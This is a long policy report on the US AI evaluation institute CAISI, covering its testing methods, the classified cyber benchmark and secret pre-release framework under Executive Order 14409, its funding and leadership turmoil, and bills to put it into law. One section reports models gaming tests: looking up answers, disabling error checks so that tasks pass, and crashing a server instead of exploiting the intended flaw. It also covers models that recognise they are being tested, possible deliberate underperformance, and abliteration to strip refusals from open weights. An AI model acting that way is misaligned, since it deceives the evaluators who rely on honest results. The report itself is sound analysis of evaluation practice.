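Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs only on the systems of its developer or a cloud provider. CAISI could download the DeepSeek and GLM models and test them on its own servers, but it queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so those questions left its control. Contracts can forbid a company to keep the questions or train on them, and there is no public sign that any company has done either. Still, keeping the questions secret depends more on trust when the model is closed. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the questions for mistakes.

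### What a capability test can show

A model may fail a task that it could do because evaluators gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. A capability score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model could do for someone with more patience or skill.

The institute's results depended partly on how it ran the tests. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered research questions better when it had software for analysing biological data, and its scores sometimes exceeded those of human experts. The test version of o1 had trouble using tools, and the evaluators warned that a better-adjusted version might do better. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI also limits how much text a model can read and write during agent tasks. This makes comparisons fairer, but a well-funded attacker could let a model process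 much more.

Safeguard tests have a similar problem. CAISI's jailbreak tests measure how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. But someone who has downloaded the weights can alter them to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique known as abliteration, so even a very high refusal rate is weak protection for an open-weight model.

Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests and had people check the successful cases. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by looking up the answer online, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 twice found newer versions of the software with the bug already fixed. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed the automatic check on five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the problem, for instance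 by disabling the part of the program that raised the error.

In one CVE-Bench task, CAISI wanted GPT-4o to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. The model instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. This doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw, though an attacker might be satisfied with the result.

CAISI thinks successful cheating is relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though it warns that its search may have missed some cases. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded. The small number of successes suggests that cheating didn't change the main rankings, but more capable agents may find more ways to cheat.

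Test results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Recognising a test does not give a model skills it lacks, so a good score on a hard task is still evidence of ability. But the model could refuse a harmful request that it would comply with elsewhere, or deliberately perform below its ability. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 describe checks for errors in how CAISI ran the models, such as reproducing some of the developers' results, but they do not describe a check for deliberate underperformance.

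### Why the published reports concentrate on Chinese models

NIST says it publishes evaluations of Chinese models because the president told it to. The AI Action Plan directs the institute to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. NIST also lists assessing American systems among the institute's tasks, but without an instruction to publish the results.

The obvious criticism is that the public learns most about the models the US government can influence least. The institute has published only a few of the more than 40 evaluations it says it has completed, and Americans use American companies' models far more than GLM-5.2. A one-sided choice of reports can also make American models look safer than they are, even if every published figure is correct.

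The Commerce Department also has a political interest in the results. It promotes American AI abroad, so it is not an ideal judge of foreign competitors, and Lutnick greeted the 2025 DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates". But the institute later published findings that didn't suit that message, including DeepSeek V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks.

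Some reasons for keeping American results private are good. Publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers, and a detailed account of how a model assists with weapons could itself be dangerous. But these are mostly reasons to delay or redact a report. The two 2024 reports published scores and an unflattering finding about Claude's safeguards without including instructions for misuse.

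The institute still publishes some results for American models because it needs them for comparison. The appendix to its report on GLM-5.2 includes its exploit score for Mythos Preview. The safeguard results in that report also cover American models, although for biology CAISI measured only how readily and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

As of late November 2026, the institute seems to have published no model evaluation since Kimi K3's in July. It already has much of the material to resume with an American model, because CAISI ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through the same nine capability benchmarks as GLM-5.2 and tested their safeguards as well.

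## The classified cyber test for new models under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a test of new AI models' hacking ability in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. The test identifies models that the government would like to examine before their developers give them to any outside partner. Its tasks and pass mark are classified, whereas the scores of models such as GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber benchmarks are public.

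### From Claude Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to a limited group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

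Glasswing was a private version of the process Trump later ordered. Anthropic alone judged that the model was dangerous, chose who would get it early and decided how long their head start should last. That spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

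Some early ideas were much stricter than the final order. In early May the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have required vetting before release. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model.

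Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing. He said he did not want to do anything that could impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked for up to 30 days.

If the best Chinese models are six to eight months behind, as the institute estimates, a 90-day wait would use up roughly three-eighths to half of the American lead in released models, and a 30-day wait a sixth at most. But the cut from 90 days to 30 took away two-thirds of government testers' time, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent had shown that longer study can matter.

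### What section 3 sets up

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the test and design a voluntary framework around it. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (who heads the White House's cybersecurity office), the president's science adviser and NIST.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the benchmark's contents or the threshold. The Congressional Research Service warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. A very low threshold might leave agencies that have lost staff with more models than they could test properly.

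The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. In the Federal Register, the phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to include the decision on each model, as does Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. This reading is probably right, since the order gives that decision to no one else.

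Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

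The order sets a maximum of 30 days for the government's access, so a developer that gave three days would still comply. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. News reports often describe the access as lasting 30 days before release, which is misleading on both points.

### A calendar for an imaginary model

Suppose an American developer is finishing a model called Heron and wants to release it at the end of March 2027. If the developer uses every part of the framework, the calendar might look like this.

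| Date | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The developer may choose not to ask |
| 25 January | The NSA's director decides that it is | No deadline for the decision |
| 1 February | The developer gives the government access | Voluntary; lasts up to 30 days |
| February | Officials and the developer choose a browser maker, two banks and a power company as trusted partners | No criteria for choosing them |
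| 3 March | The trusted partners receive Heron | The 30 days are over |
| March | The partners use Heron to find and fix flaws in their own systems | No minimum or maximum length |
| 31 March | The developer releases Heron to the public | No government approval needed |

If Heron had scored below the threshold in January, the rest of the calendar would not have applied. The developer could also have ignored the framework and released Heron on 1 February without breaching the order.

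Suppose that on 20 February government testers find that Heron can take over a widely used type of web server without human help. They can tell the developer, warn the server's maker, and ask the developer to delay the release or strengthen safeguards, but Section 3 doesn't let them require either. The order also doesn't require a new test if the developer keeps training Heron after January, even though more training may make it better at hacking.

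The schedule starts only when a developer chooses to contact the government, and every step leads up to a release. But a model can do damage before it is released. Several of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened while the companies were testing their own systems, and neither access before release nor a careful choice of partners would have prevented them.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

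Heron's trusted partners might find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Two banks could report the same flaw to the same small team of volunteer programmers, or a power company could mistake a partner's scan for an attack. Trump told the Treasury in section 2(d) to set up a clearinghouse for such problems, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its job is to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

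The government calls the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* dates its launch to July 2026, while The Next Web puts it in August. The administration has not published Gold Eagle's partners or their terms of participation, so it is hard to tell whether the clearinghouse has sped up any repairs.

The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could also attract attackers. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would be especially valuable to a thief, who could use it without having a model like Heron.

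Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Biometric Update questions whether these small organisations have the staff to operate such tools securely. Section 2(e) separately concerns grants for developing AI tools that detect flaws.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) is a rule of interpretation under which no official can cite section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for AI models. Biometric Update slightly overstates this rule by describing it as an express prohibition on treating the framework as a licensing system. The rule only denies agencies a new power, and section 5 confirms that they keep the powers Congress has already given them.

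On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because the department used a different source of authority. Section 3(c) also gives developers little to use in court, since the order creates no legally enforceable rights. A company that felt forced into the framework would have to argue that the agency lacked authority under some other law or had broken a law that applies to it.

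*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework was "voluntary" in name only after those export controls. Its main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners instead. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

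This example is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI waited for the government, but weaker evidence of why. The think tank believes that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI also sells to federal agencies and wants their help with security, which gave it other reasons to accept a 12-day delay. The order also offers developers less protection than an ordinary licensing law would. OpenAI waited without a published standard, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal, which a licensing law would normally provide.

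### From NIST to the NSA

The institute leads testing under its own agreements with developers, but the order doesn't mention it, and Gizmodo reported in June on a White House directive that curbed it. Under section 3, NIST is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult about the test and the framework, and the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about the threshold. OpenAI's request in August to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of cyber testing therefore went against the order's division of work.

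Involving the NSA makes sense because it protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones, so its staff know what a skilled attack requires. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane makes a similar point, that the government can see threats and use classified systems that companies cannot. But because the NSA exploits flaws in foreign software, it may want to keep secret some of the flaws that a new model finds, while the trusted partners want to fix them all.

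The test is also limited to hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would stay below the threshold. The institute could still examine the model under a testing agreement, if the developer had one.

### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

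Officials briefed companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. That is odd, because Trump had told the agencies to design the framework with AI developers. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies may have heard the ideas without seeing the text.

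Little is publicly known about the framework's contents, and that information comes mostly from unnamed sources. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the framework would cover only American developers' top products. If so, it would not apply to Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Officials discussed open-source models at the August briefings, which Nvidia's staff attended, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) gives no details.

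The framework was still unpublished in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no indication of when it might be released. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The trusted partners are also secret, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) still asked in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

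Secrecy affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't tell whether its next model will be covered, or what it would be agreeing to by taking part.

#### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury Departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The parties reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the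 government declined to produce the key documents.

It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to give Protect Democracy an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

| Records | Date | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations |
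| Draft executive order, with a discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

The draft order's date shows that government lawyers were still discussing legal authority three days after Trump was due to sign. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle.

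The government's position on secrecy seems to have changed. TecnoAndroid wrote in September that only parts of the process were classified and that the framework was not. It also reported that a spokesperson had said unclassified material would not necessarily be shared with everyone. By the end of October the government was withholding the framework partly on national security grounds, which apply only to classified records. Either officials classified it later or the earlier description was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

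#### Known uses

Only a few models are publicly linked to the process. According to CBS News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". GPT-5.6 went through a similar process in June, before the framework existed.

The index suggests that officials were using the main parts of the system by late June. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and more than a month before the agencies finished the framework. The index does not name the models, so the link to GPT-5.6 is an inference. It describes all 28 messages as concerning access to a "covered model", which implies that either the NSA had set a threshold by late June or officials applied the label afterwards.

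The government also says in the index that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve or reject them. If so, a hospital or water company that isn't already a customer may have little chance of getting early access, however badly it needs it.

### Who should check the NSA's judgement?

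The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark overlooks an important kind of attack, no outside expert can notice. The director could make the same mistake with every model, and the results would still look consistent.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP,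 the federal programme for approving cloud services.

The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The ones the Federation names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is bad. They would still be better than no outside check, since technical experts can catch errors even when they have little power to get them corrected.

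A more practical objection is that another assessor would slow the test. The Federation concedes that adding one would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Access lasts at most 30 days, so even one extra week would matter. The centres could save most of that time by checking the benchmark between releases, when no developer is waiting, and reviewing individual models only when the result is close or disputed.

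Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test itself. Hickok, who is critical of the order, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. It also keeps the questions out of training data. Semafor's commentator says the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help in both attack and defence. On this view, the government has no safety verdict to withhold from the public, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

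Those arguments don't require the government to keep everything secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes protecting details that could help an attacker but publishing the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. The institute already publishes exploit scores without the exploits. The NSA could likewise describe its threshold in general terms, for instance as the ability to break into a modern browser without human help, and keep the tasks classified.

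Secrecy is hardest to defend in the choice of trusted partners. Early access can be worth a lot of money. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use their role against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration gives one party's national committee early access before an election but refuses it to the other's. Neither has shown that such abuse has occurred, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

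The Federation suggests that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the organisation maintains software on which many hospitals depend. The government says it withholds the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists, but that reason would not apply to these criteria, since publishing them would not identify any customer.

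## The institute's budget, leadership and independence

Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be a new task for NIST, whose institute struggled with its existing work in 2026. The institute lost two directors between April and July, and its congressional funding has stayed at about $10 million a year.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress provided $10 million for the institute in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026. President Biden's budget proposal for fiscal 2025 sought close to $50 million extra for NIST's AI work, much of it for the institute, but Congress funded most agencies that year at roughly the previous year's level.

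Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as "up to $10 million", so the full amount isn't guaranteed. NIST doesn't seem to publish what the institute spends.

The institute also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace old computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of the loan. Agencies normally repay at least part of what they borrow from the fund, so the loan doesn't permanently raise the institute's budget, and repaying it from the remaining $10 million a year would strain its finances.

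NIST does not seem to publish the institute's staff numbers either, but the budget suggests an upper limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. The institute could have more staff only if they cost less or someone else paid for some of them.

Transformer reports that many consider the institute's current employees some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July. But companies can pay such people far more than the government can. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House hearing that month that the institute should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. He agreed that this would take more money.

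### The comparison with Britain

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that the institute's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had almost six times the institute's funding. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan, which brings the institute's funding to $15 million. The first ratio implies a UK budget of about $80 million, and the second a little under $90 million.

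The Associated Press does not say what either figure includes. The $10 million excludes the loan and presumably also the pay of specialists from other agencies who help through the TRAINS Taskforce. UK AISI spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers. The ratio between testing budgets alone might therefore be below eight, but Britain's would probably still be much larger, even though most of the leading developers are American.

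Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it has up to twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing power, grants or higher salaries.

UK AISI's larger budget may already affect what each institute finds. Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American institute found. This is only weak evidence that the American institute found nothing, because the companies chose what to include and may have had to leave out classified findings.

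### Burns, Fall and Raman

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early 2025. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director in April 2026. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House forced him out four days after he started.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon. Burns had dealt with the financial conflict by giving up his shares. A director overseeing tests of his former employer's models might still favour that employer, but the administration has been far more relaxed about conflicts elsewhere, as its PCAST appointments show.

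Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and, before that, worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He resigned in July. The administration gave no reason, but an official claimed the post had always been interim, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

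Fall's replacement, Arvind Raman, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who was already the director of NIST. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation on 6 July, about two weeks before Fall's resignation became public. Raman became the institute's acting director while continuing to run NIST, and he still held both posts when the Associated Press published its article in November. The arrangement gives the institute a senior defender inside the Commerce Department, but Raman can spend only part of his time on the institute.

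The institute had limited influence even when it had a full-time director. In June 2026 it appears to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models only days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the models offline. Officials also briefed Fall on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the institute's evaluations had little effect on the decision and attributes it to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The institute is part of the department that formally made the decision, so the problem was not a lack of access to the department.

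Some of the administration's plans also did not mention the institute. The White House listed the Commerce Department, but not the institute, as a participant in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

### What the institute stopped publishing

The first sign of tighter control came in May, when the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within about a week of publishing it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not explain why. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they were finishing Executive Order 14409.

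That report, published in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also described a broader restriction. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order, though testing inside the government continued. The report's sources were unnamed "people familiar with the matter", some of whom thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and did not deny the report in her published comments.

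The institute's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Transformer's statement that the administration stopped the institute from publishing model assessments in June is slightly too broad. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, in line with the Action Plan, or approved each report separately.

No evaluation seems to have followed Kimi K3's. The original reason for the halt was implementation of the June order, but the White House says the framework under that order was complete by 1 August. If the halt was meant to be temporary, it appears to have continued after that reason no longer applied. Staff departures and the lack of a full-time director could also have slowed the work, but the administration has not offered that explanation.

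#### Guidance continued

The institute published advice on control incidents in October and a draft on uplift (how much a model helps someone do something harmful) in November. The Associated Press's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

Developers can use guidance to design better tests, but a hospital, a bank or a member of Congress needs an evaluation report to learn how a particular model performed. Guidance is much easier to publish under political pressure because it does not name a company whose product failed.

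#### Questions from Congress

According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The article does not name the members who asked or describe any answer. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about a different subject. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says they asked how it decides to restrict access to advanced models and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

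The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering congressional oversight requests. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of hers in nearly two years, and she set a deadline of 6 November. Her complaint concerns the department's general conduct and does not mention the institute (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

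Members of the minority party can do little when a department ignores them. Once Democrats control both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony). They could ask for the June instruction and a list of finished evaluations that the institute has not released. Those documents would settle whether officials suppressed particular findings or stopped the series.

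### Reporting to the White House

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a senior Commerce Department official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

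The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. It said the administration had recently asked institute officials to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

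The basic claim that the White House wanted direct access to the institute's leaders is fairly well supported, because The Information's sources included a current White House official who defended the change. The anonymous former officials among its sources could be wrong about details, and they may have left because they disliked the administration's plans. It is less clear how many people the arrangement covers and whether anyone has put it in writing.

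The leadership has since changed again, with the administration announcing Cairncross's departure on 19 November. A person familiar with the change told the *Wall Street Journal* that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (reprinted by the *Hindustan Times* as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, is now also acting national cyber director while the Senate considers a permanent replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the reporting arrangement is still in place, some of the institute's staff may now answer to him.

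#### Will closeness soften the findings?

Critics fear that White House officials will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He said this approach overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

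The institute was never legally independent of the president, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. It is controlled by the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. The White House was able to remove Burns and stop publications before anyone reported a plan to move staff. A new reporting line therefore gives the White House less new power than it appears to.

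It could change how early officials get involved. When the White House blocks a finished report, the people who wrote it know what it said. If political staff discuss the work every week, they can influence which models the institute tests, which risks it examines and how it words its conclusions, and outsiders would find this influence much harder to detect. Officials might also want a harsher report on a company they dislike. The treatment of Burns suggests this is a real possibility for Anthropic.

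No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered. The critics' strongest evidence is the missing reports, which affect what the public knows more than what the institute tells officials.

Supporters reply that closeness could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The Anthropic episode supports their case, since the institute had relevant test results in June but apparently little influence over what happened. An official who sees Kratsios regularly has a better chance of being heard than one who must go through NIST and then the commerce secretary. Kratsios also publicly supported more resources for the institute.

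The money had not arrived by November, when the Associated Press still reported a budget of $10 million a year. Kratsios may also have his own view of the institute's purpose. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports him saying in January 2026 that it should focus on technical standards. By July he was emphasizing model testing. The shift probably helps the testing staff, but it also shows how much their work depends on the views of one or two people.

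### What a law could change

Because no statute establishes the institute, a commerce secretary could close it or give its work to another office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort to pass such a statute, argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start its own agency. He wants a lasting body whose evaluations can help regulators of particular industries, such as medicine or aviation. Transformer adds that securing the institute's future might make it easier to recruit staff.

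A statute can also authorise a budget, but this does not guarantee the money. An authorisation sets an amount that Congress may provide, and Congress decides each year how much to appropriate. The institute could have an authorisation of $100 million and still receive only $10 million.

Congress could go further and set qualifications or a fixed term for the director, though the Supreme Court has in recent years limited Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal. But even a requirement that the president explain a dismissal to Congress would have made Burns's removal more awkward.

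A legal duty to publish evaluations would probably make the most difference to the public. For example, a law could require the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of the model's release, with classified material and trade secrets removed. White House officials could not then lawfully order a general halt to publication. They could still overuse the exception for classified material, so Congress would also need to receive the full reports.

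### The bills

Members of Congress produced three main proposals in 2026 to write the institute into law.

| Proposal | Money for the institute | Main changes to the institute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | No figure reported | Establishes it by statute | Introduced on 26 February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department; it would license and oversee independent auditors | Discussion draft released on 4 June 2026; sponsors then pursued parts of it separately |
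| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (House) | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Establishes it as the Center for AI Security and Innovation; limits the number of expert hires; orders a study of whether to move it | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026 |

Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsor the Senate bill. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, it would also expand the hiring of technical AI experts across the government, release public datasets and set up prize competitions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

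The Great American AI Act is much more ambitious. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo an outside audit twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The institute would license the auditors. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, so even under this bill the institute could not directly make a company fix a model.

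The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. In Transformer's view, the bill has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats considered this provision too broad.

H.R. 9363 avoids that fight by dealing mainly with the institute itself. Its weakness is its $20 million in funding, which Obernolte called "insufficient" even though the bill is his own. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it because no one yet knew the right figure. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported a higher figure, and Lofgren said she would have voted for $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

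Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on expert hires. With $20 million, the institute could do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more", Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer.

The study of a possible move matters because some members of Congress doubt that the institute belongs in the Commerce Department. The department exists largely to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in an important American product. Lawmakers have discussed moving the institute to the Energy Department, which has experience with national security and powerful computers, or to the Defense or State Department. A move to the Defense Department would probably make public reports even rarer.

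Reports on these bills in Roll Call, FedScoop, MeriTalk and Transformer mention neither a protected term for the director nor a requirement to publish evaluations. If the final texts also lack these provisions, the bills would protect the institute from abolition but would not have prevented Burns's removal or the halt in publication.

Neither chamber seems to have passed any of the bills by early December 2026. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. H.R. 9363 is well placed for another attempt because members of both parties voted for it, Kratsios supports a statute in principle, and the main disagreement is about how much to spend.

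### What the companies want

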